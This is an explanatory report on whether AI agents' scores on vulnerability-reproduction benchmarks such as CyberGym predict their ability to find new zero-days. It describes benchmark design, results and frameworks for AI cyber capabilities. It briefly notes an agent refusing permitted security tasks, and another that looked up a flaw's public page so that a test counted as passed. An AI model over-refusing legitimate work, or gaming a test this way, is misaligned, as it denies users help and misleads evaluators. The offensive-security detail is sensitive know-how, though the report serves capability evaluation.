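# What reproducing known vulnerabilities implies about AI discovery of new ones

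## Known vulnerabilities, zero-days and the inference between them

Vulnerability reproduction means producing an input that triggers a specific, known flaw in software. Security engineers do it when a bug report arrives without a working demonstration. AI developers also use it to test AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line to work through a task over many steps. The tester gives the agent a short description of the flaw, the vulnerable source code and a copy of the program to run, then checks whether the agent can make the program fail in that way. Developers and outside evaluators often treat the score as a sign of the agent's ability to find flaws that nobody has yet reported, which the test does not require it to do.

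### The life of a memory-safety bug

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) built from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in open-source software. One of these is in a program's dnie module, which unpacks compressed data without properly checking their unpacked length. This can cause a heap buffer overflow. A buffer is a block of memory that a program sets aside for data, and the heap is the region from which it takes such blocks while it runs. If the module sets aside 1,000 bytes and the data unpack to 1,200, the last 200 bytes overwrite whatever lies next in memory. The program often just crashes, but an attacker who chooses those 200 bytes well may be able to control what it does next.

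Bugs of this type are common in C and C++, which leave it to the programmer to stay within the bounds of a buffer. Wang and colleagues cite reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which memory-safety flaws make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities.

A vulnerability begins when a programmer adds faulty code to a project. The code works on ordinary data, so the flaw goes unnoticed, and each release that includes it spreads it to more machines. If someone finds the flaw before the software's maintainers know of it, it is called a zero-day, because the maintainers have had zero days to fix it. The term describes what the maintainers know, and their learning of the flaw does not by itself change the code or the danger to anyone running it.

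In the dnie case, a machine found the vulnerability. All of CyberGym's vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service for open-source projects. Fuzzing automatically runs a program on a very large number of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Much of the software under test is library code, which does nothing until another program calls it, so engineers write a harness, a small program that feeds an input to the code and reports what happens. Watching for crashes alone misses some errors, because an overflow of a few bytes may not damage anything that matters in that run. Engineers therefore compile the program with sanitizers, which add checks around risky operations such as reading and writing memory. When a check fails, the program stops at once and prints a detailed error report. Sanitizers catch only certain classes of error, and would not detect, for example,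 a login page that accepts the wrong password.

OSS-Fuzz started in 2016 and has since found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects. For each one, it saves the input that caused the crash, reports the flaw to the project's developers, and keeps running that input against new versions of the code. The input stops causing a crash once the maintainers add a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw if the patch is complete.

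A patch protects users only once they install it, and many install it late. Until then the flaw is an n-day, a vulnerability that has been disclosed or patched but is still present on systems whose owners have not updated them. The "n" stands for the number of days since the flaw became public, and some writers use "one-day" for the same thing. An n-day can be easier to attack than a zero-day because anyone can compare the old code with the new to see what the maintainers changed, and attackers routinely do. The flaw remains on each machine until its owner installs the update, which may never happen on neglected machines.

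Finding a flaw and reproducing one can take very different amounts of effort. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports, and much longer when no usable demonstration existed. They also cite a median of 324 days for fuzzing tools to reveal vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts a person's working hours and the second counts the time that passes while machines run. Still, they give a first reason to ask how well skill at reproducing vulnerabilities predicts skill at finding them.

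### Proofs of concept and exploits

The crashing input that OSS-Fuzz saves is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or program that shows a vulnerability exists by triggering it. For the dnie bug, a PoC would be data that unpacks to more than the buffer can hold. It would stop the program but give an attacker nothing else. An exploit is a PoC developed further to give an attacker something more, such as control of the program. Developing one can be hard because the attacker has to arrange memory so that the overflowing bytes land somewhere useful, and has to get past defences in operating systems and browsers.

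Separate benchmarks test reproducing a known vulnerability and exploiting one, and news reports sometimes conflate them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes CyberGym as a vulnerability-reproduction benchmark and ExploitGym as its follow-on for exploitation, with 898 vulnerabilities that maintainers have since patched. An agent passes a CyberGym task by triggering the flaw and an ExploitGym task by turning a known flaw into a working attack. Neither task, in its usual form, requires the agent to find a flaw that its testers did not already know about.

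A flaw can be a zero-day whether or not an exploit for it exists. A researcher may have a PoC for a zero-day but never manage to exploit it, and a criminal can buy a reliable exploit for a flaw that was patched three years ago. Headline counts sometimes mix the two. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, in November 2026, it reported working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, 588 of these were previously unknown. The other 360 were therefore already known, so the exploits for them are evidence about the model's ability to exploit flaws but not about its ability to discover them.

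### From a reproduction score to a rate of discovery

An agent that succeeds on half of CyberGym's tasks has triggered about 750 known vulnerabilities, each from a description. In open-ended hunting, an agent searches code for any unknown vulnerability, with no description of what is there. This section examines whether reproducing a given share of known vulnerabilities implies that an agent can find unknown ones at some rate.

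The two quantities have different forms. A reproduction score is a fraction,

*r* = vulnerabilities reproduced ÷ vulnerabilities attempted,

and its denominator is a list that the testers drew up. For hunting no such list exists, because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a program contains. The usable measure is discovery yield, *y*: the number of distinct, confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities that an agent finds for a stated budget and target. "Distinct" matters because one flaw can cause hundreds of different crashes, and "confirmed" because agents also report flaws that are not there. The budget and target matter just as much. Ten new flaws in a hobbyist's abandoned image viewer and ten in a major browser are not the same result, nor are ten for $100 and ten for $100,000.

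People who draw the inference mean different things by it. Some mean only that an agent with a high *r* will have a *y* above zero on some real software, a modest claim that a single confirmed discovery by such an agent supports. A developer comparing a new model with its predecessor needs the stronger claim that the model with the higher *r* also has the higher *y*. Forecasting how many new flaws an agent will find on a given budget requires a curve from *r* to *y*, which would probably differ between targets.

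There is good reason to expect some connection between reproducing known vulnerabilities and finding new ones. To trigger a known flaw deep inside a program, an agent must work out how input gets from the program's entry point to the faulty lines, and build an input that passes every check on the way. Proving a new flaw of the same type requires the same work, so an agent that fails even when given a description of the bug is unlikely to do better without one.

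Two differences between CyberGym tasks and the search for zero-days weaken this inference. The description in a CyberGym task normally gives the flaw's approximate location, type and root cause, so the agent need not decide where to look or judge whether suspicious code is faulty. The flaws are also a selected group, because fuzzing found all of them. The zero-days that remain in the same projects are those that years of fuzzing have so far missed and those that programmers have recently added, and they may need a different kind of search.

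Rediscovery, which means finding a known vulnerability without being told about it, falls between reproduction and open-ended hunting. An evaluator can test for it by withholding the description and checking the result against the known answer. Both rediscovery and reproduction tests can be contaminated if a model's training data include the answers or close variants of them. The vulnerabilities in CyberGym became public between January 2017 and April 2025, so the training data of a model with a later cutoff may include the patches. This could raise *r* without changing *y*.

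A description of a benchmark can easily treat reproducing known vulnerabilities as finding new ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) lists CyberGym among benchmarks that evaluate the ability of language models to "find novel vulnerabilities". CyberGym does have an open-ended setting that omits the vulnerability description, but its primary task is reproducing known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic calls it a reproduction benchmark elsewhere. The phrase may just be shorthand, but a reader who doesn't know how the benchmark works will think the testers measured discovery directly.

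### Two kinds of validity

Psychologists and other test designers use "ecological validity" for how closely a test's conditions resemble the real activity it stands for, and "predictive validity" for how well its scores forecast a separately measured outcome.

Suppose a restaurant wants to hire cooks who can cope with a full dining room. It could try out each applicant in its own kitchen, with real customers, on a quiet Tuesday afternoon. This trial has high ecological validity because the setting is realistic. But only three orders come in and every applicant manages them, so the trial has almost no predictive validity, and the owner cannot learn from it who will cope on a Saturday night. The restaurant could instead give applicants a ten-minute written quiz on scaling recipes up and down. The quiz does not resemble cooking, but it has predictive validity if the restaurant's records consistently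 show that applicants with high marks become the cooks who cope.

Real bug hunters get no description of the bug, so reproduction tasks have limited ecological validity. Reproduction scores may still forecast discovery, since an artificial task can draw on the ability that matters. Using real bugs in real projects, which benchmark developers often present as a strength, does not establish that the scores do so. The only direct test is to measure *r* for several models, measure *y* for the same models on the same targets with the same budget, and see whether the two rise together.

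Even a strong correlation between reproducing known vulnerabilities and discovering new ones can stop holding. If newer models improve at both tasks because they write better code in general, reproduction scores will predict discovery for as long as that remains the cause. Once developers train models specifically on reproduction tasks, those scores can rise without any improvement in discovery.

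### Why the answer matters

Developers publish system cards with their models, which describe what the model can do and how they tested it for dangers. According to Wang and colleagues, developers have included CyberGym results in the system cards of several model families, such as Claude, Kimi and GLM. These results help inform decisions that are largely about unknown vulnerabilities.

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) to decide when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. The framework has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model with tools reaches Critical if it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" across many hardened, critical real-world systems "without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets given only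 a high-level goal. Safeguards are required before deployment for a model at High and during development for one at Critical. At Critical, OpenAI also commits to halting further development until it has specified the safeguards.

The High level also covers discovery. A model can reach it by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", and in a December 2025 post on cyber resilience, OpenAI explained the level partly in terms of working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems.

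The wording of the Critical level may change. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restated it as the standard in force, when the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level. Eleven days later, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI has continued to apply the level since then. It gave Astra the first Critical designation in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, and gave GPT-6 Cyber the same designation in November.

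OpenAI reported both scores on known vulnerabilities and real discoveries for its cyber models. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, and OpenAI's researchers used the newer model to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high in severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Company researchers had also used GPT-5.6 Cyber to find two zero-days in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often*. OpenAI still rated that model High, so finding a few new flaws is not enough to make a model Critical. The Critical threshold depends on how many hardened systems a model can break and how little human help it needs, and a score on known bugs doesn't directly measure either.

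Under the framework, OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it can build or adopt capability evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". It also says that it needs evaluations cheap enough to run on every new model, with occasional deeper studies to validate them. A reproduction benchmark is well suited to being run on every new model. If its scores overstate an agent's ability to find new vulnerabilities, a developer may hold back a tool that defenders could have used. If they understate it, a model that finds hundreds of zero-days could be released with safeguards meant for a weaker one, and the maintainers of the affected software would have had no reason to prepare.

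## How a reproduction task works and which real work it resembles

CyberGym draws its tasks from 188 open-source projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Wang and colleagues call its main task Level 1, and other levels provide more or less information.

### A Level 1 task from start to finish

The agent starts with a folder that contains the project's source code from just before the maintainers fixed the flaw, a text file describing the flaw, and brief instructions. The median codebase has 1,117 files and 387,491 lines, and the median description has 24 words. At this level, the folder does not include the patch, the patched code or the crashing input that OSS-Fuzz saved.

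The agent must use this material to produce a single input file, the PoC. It submits the file through a script, which runs the vulnerable program on it and returns the program's exit code and printed output. The program has sanitizers built in, so the output includes a report of any memory error they catch. The agent can then change the file and try again. Wang and colleagues allowed 100 steps per task in their main experiments.

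To pass, the file must trigger a sanitizer crash in the unpatched version but not in the patched one. The patched run ties the crash to the right flaw, because a crash that the patch removes very probably came from the code the maintainers changed. The agent is never shown the result of that run and is told to stop once the program crashes, so it may trigger a different bug, stop, and fail.

The descriptions are based on the short messages that maintainers attach to code changes to say what each change does. Wang and colleagues first discarded flaws whose messages were too vague to help, such as one that mentioned only an illegal memory access. They then had a language model, GPT-4.1, rephrase each remaining patch's message as a description of the flaw, keeping any function and file names and leaving out how to fix it. When they checked 150 of the flaws they kept, six had descriptions without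 enough detail to locate the problem. Every description therefore draws on the work of someone who had already understood and repaired the flaw, and the benchmark over-represents flaws that maintainers explained well.

One of the paper's examples is a flaw in GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program with about two million lines of code. The flaw is in the function that reads MNG files, an animated relative of the PNG image format. The description included the function's name and the error, which was a failure to check that the file's loop blocks were at least five bytes long.

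An agent running GPT-4.1 searched the code for the function's name and read the lines that handle loop blocks. It also found a sample MNG file in the project's tests and installed a tool to view the file's raw bytes. Then it made a tiny MNG file with an empty loop block, which the program read without an error. On the next try it put one byte in the block, and the sanitizer reported that the program had read past the end of a heap buffer.

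The description named the function, the type of block and the missing check, and the testers supplied a program that would read an MNG file and report any memory error. The agent worked out how the format marks the start of a file and the length of a block, and it learned from a failed attempt that an empty block was not enough. It did not have to find this function in two million lines of code or notice that the check for a five-byte minimum was missing.

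This was one of the easier tasks. The input that OSS-Fuzz had saved for the GraphicsMagick flaw is 17 bytes long, while the median across the benchmark is 259 bytes. Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 55.3% of the flaws whose saved input was under 10 bytes, but no more than 14.5% in any of the groups above 100 bytes, which together make up about two thirds of the tasks. A long input usually means the program has a complicated file format, with many checks that a file must pass before it reaches the faulty code. The description rarely helps with passing those checks, which a person proving a new flaw would also have to do.

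### Scores from the first paper to late 2026

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score on the full benchmark in Wang and colleagues' paper, at 17.9%. On a random subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 22.0% when it could reason at length before acting and 7.7% with minimal reasoning. Running the full benchmark without extended reasoning cost about $3,000, or roughly $2 per task.

To attempt these tasks, a model needs agent software, which carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with four such programs, and each solved between 7.2% and 9.4% of the tasks. The four together solved 18.4%, because they did well on different tasks. Some failures had little to do with security. For example, o4-mini often stopped to ask for confirmation when there was no user to answer.

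Later results for GPT-5 suggest that agent software and settings can matter much more than those four scores imply. Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym*, which collects published results, lists GPT-5 at 39.4% with high reasoning in OpenHands, the software Wang and colleagues used for their main results. It also lists GPT-5 at 60.2% with medium reasoning in SageAgent, another agent program. These entries are second-hand and may not cover the same 300 tasks, but a rise from 22.0% to 60.2% is too large to come from the choice of tasks alone. According to *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, a post by the security vendor depthfirst, Anthropic also credited better agent software when it reported about 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

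Anthropic's reported scores for its later models are easier to compare, because each model had one attempt at each of Wang and colleagues' 1,507 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 65%, Claude Opus 4.6 67% and Claude Mythos Preview 83%.

By June 2026 the leading models had similar scores. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *GPT-5.5-Cyber schlägt Mythos 5 im Cyber-Benchmark*, OpenAI reported 85.6% for the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber and 81.8% for an earlier version, and its chart showed 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics of Anthropic's claims about Mythos had already pointed out that the ordinary GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

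The highest scores since then have come from larger systems. In August, the security company TrendAI (2026) announced a score of 97% with an engine that combines seven models from four providers. The previous leader had scored 93.2%. Such a result is evidence of what a security company can build around several models, and it is not comparable with the score of a single model that gets one attempt per task.

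At scores this high, the benchmark no longer separates strong systems well. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* describes a noisy practical ceiling, where the difference between 90% and 95% may come from tuning a system to the benchmark. The company recommends moving to tests that include finding an unknown vulnerability and that count false alarms.

When OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported how well the model turned known flaws into working exploits. Astra scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores were lower on ExploitGym, at 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for Sol. OpenAI also added newer tests because it was concerned that exposure to older vulnerabilities had affected the results.

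### Browsers, the Linux kernel and less help

A score near the maximum on CyberGym does not mean that a model can reproduce nearly every known flaw. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that existing benchmarks are too easy, and they name CyberGym in several of their criticisms. They think an agent can succeed without studying the wider code because a fuzzing harness accepts only a file of bytes, which the agent can simply alter. They also object that the descriptions can name the vulnerable function, and that most programs in existing benchmarks are simpler than a browser or an operating system.

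Their own benchmark has 344 known flaws in three very large targets. Of these, 103 are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and 104 are in SpiderMonkey, its equivalent in Firefox. The other 137 are in the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. The agent's PoC is a program, written in JavaScript for the browser engines and in C for the kernel. It often has to put the target into an unusual internal state before the flaw can appear, which is hard to do by changing bytes at random.

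Lee and colleagues also replaced the rule for deciding whether a PoC passes. They point out that a PoC may reach the right flaw by a route that the maintainers' patch failed to close. It would then still crash the patched program, so CyberGym's rule would reject it. In SEC-bench Pro, a language model looks at how the PoC behaves on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions of the program and judges whether it triggered the intended flaw. When Lee and colleagues checked these judgements, 99.1% of the PoCs the model accepted were correct, and it accepted 97.2% of the correct ones.

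The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, solved 58% of the 344 tasks. GLM-5, which anyone can download, solved 13, or about 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 often ran out of time but solved most of the tasks it finished, so its score depends partly on the time limit.

SEC-bench Pro's targets and the form of its PoCs are closer to real security research than CyberGym's. Lee and colleagues say it measures how well models hunt real vulnerabilities, but each task concerns a disclosed bug and comes with specific instructions for triggering it, so the agent knows that the flaw exists and which one it has to reach.

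In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their agent on 100 flaws from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for showing how to exploit the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent started with the maintainers' patch, the kernel source code and a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running the kernel from just before the patch. It could also pause the kernel and inspect its memory, but had no internet access.

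GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at its highest reasoning setting, reproduced 56 of the flaws in a single run, at an average of about $4 and 19 minutes per flaw. GPT-5.1 Codex, at a medium setting, reproduced 47. A second run of Codex Max reproduced 52, not all of them the same, which brought the number reproduced at least once to 63. Another attempt at the rest added one more, and further attempts added none. Some of the remaining failures may come from limits of this system that more attempts at the same settings won't overcome.

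The patches came with the maintainers' explanatory messages. Pu and colleagues also tested the two models without these messages, so the agents could still see which lines had changed but had no written explanation. The stronger model's successes fell from 56 to 39, a drop of about three in ten, and the other model's fell to 36.

Pu and colleagues also looked at why the agents failed. In every failed run where the stronger model had set a point at which to pause the kernel, the kernel reached that point, so getting to the relevant code was usually not the obstacle. They also examined 13 flaws that no version of the system had reproduced. In eight cases, the agent failed because it misunderstood the cause. In one of these, it kept trying to corrupt the kind of kernel object mentioned in the patch and its message, but the flaw damaged a related object that neither mentioned. An agent with no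 patch to read would have to work out the cause with even less help.

### Comparing the task with n-day work and with hunting

Attackers reproduce an n-day as a first step toward an exploit. Maintainers reproduce flaws to confirm bug reports, while security teams reproduce them to learn which versions of their software are vulnerable and which patches to install first. CyberGym's task shares most of its features with this work and fewer with zero-day hunting.

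Anyone working on an n-day has something like CyberGym's description, whether it is a public advisory, a patch or a bug report. Wang and colleagues chose the Level 1 task partly because public vulnerability reports often contain only text and no working PoC. Their descriptions may be more helpful than many real advisories, since they come from the patch's own message and the vague ones have been filtered out. But an n-day attacker can usually compare the old code with the new, which a Level 1 agent cannot do. The task may therefore be easier than n-day work in one respect and harder in another. A zero-day hunter has no description, and the drop that Pu and colleagues saw when they removed a few lines of explanation suggests that this is a serious loss.

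CyberGym supplies the same harness that the project uses every day, which is realistic for a maintainer who receives a report from OSS-Fuzz. An attacker, however, has to reach the flaw through the finished product, which may reject the input before it gets to the faulty code or may not use that code at all. A zero-day hunter has the same problem and must also decide which of a project's many entry points to try. Reproduction with a harness still takes more than blind changes to bytes, so the criticism that it amounts to only that goes too far. In the GraphicsMagick example, the agent read the relevant function before it made its first file, and the low scores on long inputs suggest that agents cannot get far without understanding the format.

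A CyberGym agent works on code that certainly contains the flaw, and the testers have confirmed that some input triggers it, so if an attempt fails, the agent should try something else. An n-day attacker can usually be nearly as confident after learning which versions the flaw affects. Someone hunting for new flaws who has spent a day on a suspicious function without a crash cannot tell whether the function is safe or the attempts were poor. Knowing when to give up and avoiding false alarms are both large parts of a hunter's skill. Lee and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which language models produced many false alarms on real software with no known vulnerability. CyberGym results would barely reflect this weakness, because an agent that makes a wrong claim about a flaw faces no penalty beyond failing the task, which it would have failed anyway.

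CyberGym's crash signal is close to the one in zero-day hunting and n-day research when the software is open source and the flaw is a memory error, because people doing either can compile sanitizers into their own copies of a program and get the same reports. After a crash, CyberGym has a patched version to show whether the agent triggered the right flaw, and someone studying an n-day often has one too. No patched version exists for a zero-day, so the hunter has to work out what caused the crash, whether anyone has reported it before and whether an attacker could reach the flaw.

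The instruction to stop at the first crash suits a maintainer, who only needs to see the program fail before starting a repair. After a crash, an attacker still has to build the exploit, and a hunter has to keep looking because the same code may contain an unknown number of other flaws. CyberGym also lets an agent use all its steps on one particular flaw, while a hunter has to divide their effort among places that may contain none.

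Level 1 closely matches the first stage of n-day work on these five features, especially when a defender does that stage with access to the source code. It matches zero-day hunting only once someone has a specific, correct suspicion about a piece of code.

### Models on real patches

If Level 1 is close to n-day work, models that do well on it should also be able to work from real patches. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel. Anthropic published the study itself, and the researchers switched off the safeguards on its public models.

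For each Firefox patch, the agent received the changed code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the test Mozilla's programmers had added with the fix, since it could have shown how to trigger the flaw. As in CyberGym, a PoC counted if it crashed the old copy but not the new one. Each model had three attempts per flaw.

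Claude Opus 4.5 produced working PoCs for 2 of the 18 flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 for 11 and Claude Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos Preview finished its first PoC in about 12 minutes and had 13 within 40 minutes. When Xiao and colleagues ran 50 trials on every flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded all 50 times on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on one.

Windows was harder in one way, because Microsoft does not publish its source code. The agents had the old and new versions of the compiled program, an automatic reconstruction of the old version's code, a list of the functions that had changed and Microsoft's short advisory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced PoCs for 13 of the 21 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 15 and Mythos Preview for 18. Mythos Preview's PoCs cost about $2,200 in total. Microsoft released the patches after every model's training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

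The results can be roughly compared with CyberGym scores. Opus 4.5 scored 51% on CyberGym but reproduced only 11% of the Firefox flaws, even with three attempts at each. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym and reproduced 78% of the Firefox flaws. The better model on CyberGym was also better on real patches, but Opus 4.5's CyberGym score was more than four times its success rate on Firefox. The figures were much closer on Windows, where Sonnet 4.6 scored 62% on the patches against 65% on CyberGym, and Mythos Preview scored 86% against 83%. With so few flaws and so few models in common, these comparisons can support a claim about which model is better, but they can't be used to predict a model's success rate on a new target.

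Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the models could turn a crash into an exploit. Mythos Preview built exploits for eight of the Firefox flaws in roughly 12 hours, and Opus 4.8 for two. They were much closer on PoCs, at 14 and 11. On Windows, Mythos Preview gained full control of the system through eight of the flaws, for $15,700 in total or about $2,000 each, and no other model did so even once. A test that ends at the crash can therefore leave out most of the difference in how useful two models would be to an n-day attacker.

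Even these tests leave out parts of a real attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, without the rest of the browser and its other defences. An attacker also has to find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Their results concern how quickly a model can do the part that used to need scarce experts. That speed matters a great deal because the median Firefox fix in the study had been public for 19 days before Mozilla released it to users.

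GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, has since shown a similar ability. According to a report dated 29 October 2026 and summarised on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it used security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet released to users to write working exploits for six releases of Firefox. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed a single click from the user. GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series, had solved fewer than 4% of the tasks in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, where nearly a third of the flaws were also in Firefox's JavaScript engine. The two tests gave the models different information and required different things of them, so the gap between the results does not measure progress between versions. But a low score on reproducing browser flaws was a poor guide to what a slightly later model could do when given Mozilla's patches.

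## What happens when the description is withheld

Running the same agent on the same flaws with and without a description shows how much of its success depends on the description. The flaws, programs and scoring stay the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the information. One way to express that difference is the told-to-untold ratio,

*R* = success rate with the information ÷ success rate without it.

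An *R* of 1 means the agent does just as well without the information, and an *R* of 10 means about nine in ten of its successes depend on it. An agent that succeeds without the information has rediscovered a known flaw.

### CyberGym's four levels

At CyberGym's Level 0, the agent gets the vulnerable code and a program to run, but no description of the vulnerability. Level 1 adds the description. Level 2 adds a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when OSS-Fuzz's saved input crashed the program, with file names and line numbers. Level 3 adds the patch and the patched code. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 at all four levels using the OpenHands agent software.

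| Level | What the agent gets | Success rate | Compared with Level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Code only | 3.5% | 1.0 |
| 1 | Code and description | 9.4% | 2.7 |
| 2 | The same, plus a stack trace | 13.1% | 3.7 |
| 3 | The same, plus the patch | 17.1% | 4.9 |

The description helped more than either of the later additions, partly because of the names it contains. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a related benchmark, successful runs typically began with the agent searching the code for function names and file paths from the description.

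Even with the patch, GPT-4.1 failed on more than four in five tasks. It often could not build an input that triggered a flaw it had already been shown, so a lack of information was not the main cause of its failures.

At Level 0, an agent has to find the flaw and then trigger it. Suppose it triggers a flaw equally often whether it found the flaw itself or read about it. Its Level 0 success rate is then its Level 1 rate multiplied by *f*, the share of the flaws it can trigger that it can also find, so *f* is 1/*R*, or about 37% for GPT-4.1. This figure applies only to the 9.4% of flaws that the model could trigger from a description, which tend to need short, simple inputs. The model might find a smaller share of the harder ones.

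Some of the Level 0 successes could have come from memory, so Wang and colleagues looked separately at the 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended. GPT-4.1 rediscovered five of them from the code alone. That is 3.5%, the same as its overall Level 0 score, so there is no sign that memory raised that score. With the description it reproduced eight, or 1.6 times as many, but this ratio depends on very few successes. If it had rediscovered three instead of five, the ratio would have been 2.7, the same as for the whole benchmark.

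### Why 3.5% is not a discovery rate

A Level 0 agent may look for any flaw, but CyberGym's usual passing rule still applies. If the agent triggers a flaw that the patch does not remove, it fails the task, even if nobody had reported that flaw.

CyberGym's Level 0 score can understate an agent's ability to find flaws because the agent gets credit only for finding the known one. Similarly, if a publisher tests a proofreader on a chapter and gives credit only for one known misprint, the proofreader could mark three others, miss that one, and score zero despite having done useful work.

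The test is also easier than a real search for vulnerabilities because the agent can still see from the harness where input enters the code. Wang and colleagues counted 1,748 harnesses across 431 OSS-Fuzz projects, about four per project, and at Level 0 the testers have already chosen one that reaches a flaw.

The 3.5% is therefore how often GPT-4.1 triggered the specific flaw known to exist in each task. It can't be converted into a rate of finding new vulnerabilities, which could be higher or lower.

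### From no information to a full bug report

The effect of information was much larger in *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from bug bounties, which are payments organisations make to outsiders for reporting flaws. *BountyBench* used 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems, with awards between $10 and $30,485. Many of these flaws are not memory errors. In Lunary, a platform for AI developers, for example, one user could delete another user's project because the code did not check permissions.

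Zhang and colleagues gave the agents information in four steps. The Detect task provides the code, the running system and any user logins, but nothing about the flaw. The second step adds the flaw's category from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of software weakness types. The third step adds the title of the bounty report, which in the Lunary case described a bug that could be used to delete any organisation's project. The last step, the Exploit task, provides the full report, a script that checks whether the attack worked, and details such as the identifier of the project to delete.

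Eight agents each had up to three attempts per task. On Detect, they succeeded on zero to five of the 40 flaws (0% to 12.5%). On Exploit, they succeeded on 32.5% to 67.5%. Together, they had 13 successes on Detect and 150 on Exploit, out of 320 each, which gives an *R* of 11.5. Among the six agents that detected at least one flaw, *R* ranged from 3.8 to 16. Part of the difference between Detect and Exploit may come from the checking script and the extra details rather than the description of the flaw.

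Success also rose at the steps in between. The agents found flaws worth $9,700 in bounties with no information and $18,705 when given the category. These totals count a flaw once for each agent that found it. When each flaw is counted only once, the total rises from $5,825 to $8,830.

This gain matters because a hunter can guess a category without knowing anything about the flaw. There are fewer than 1,000 categories, and Zhang and colleagues suggest trying them in turn as a way to turn extra computing into more discoveries. Each agent cost about $3 per flaw on average when it had the right category, so trying every category on one system could cost close to $3,000. Most of that would go on categories with nothing to find, where an agent may also raise false alarms. An experienced hunter would start with the most likely categories.

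The title sometimes gave the agent more help than intended. For example, the title for a flaw in the data-transfer program curl included the flaw's public identification number. Claude Code, which could fetch web pages, used the number to open curl's own page about the flaw, and the automatic scoring counted the task as a success.

Detect has a broader scoring rule than CyberGym's Level 0. An agent passes if it exploits any flaw the testers recorded in that version of the system, or if it causes certain kinds of damage, such as making the server unavailable or deleting data. Finding an unrecorded flaw earns no credit unless exploiting it causes such damage.

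The agent software had a large effect on Detect. OpenAI's o3 model detected five flaws when it ran in OpenAI's Codex and none in the simpler agent that Zhang and colleagues built. On Exploit, o3 succeeded on 19 flaws in Codex and 15 in the simpler agent. The simpler agent could make only 50 model calls per task, while Codex had no such limit, and searching a whole codebase probably takes more steps than following a report. Codex with o3 might have found more flaws if it had not refused 14.1% of the time on safety grounds.

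Memorization probably explains little of the success on Detect. Of the $9,700 in bounties, $7,920 was for flaws that became public after the relevant model's training cutoff.

### Earlier experiments with GPT-4

A year earlier, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) had found a similarly large effect in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They tested an agent on 15 known flaws, most of them in websites and web applications. With each flaw's public description and up to five attempts, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15, or 87%. Without the descriptions it exploited one, or 7%, which gives an *R* of 13. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none even with the descriptions.

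Fang and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 identified the right flaw without a description. It did so for five of the 15 but exploited only one of those five. If finding the flaw had been the only extra difficulty, GPT-4 should have exploited most of the five, and *R* would have been about 3. The description may have contained details that helped with the attack itself. It may also have let the agent spend all its effort on one idea instead of dividing it among several.

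The agent took fewer actions without the description, averaging 21.3 per run compared with 24.3 when it had the description. Fang and colleagues suspected that the limit on how much text GPT-4 could handle at once was part of the reason, and they expected better planning and exploration to help.

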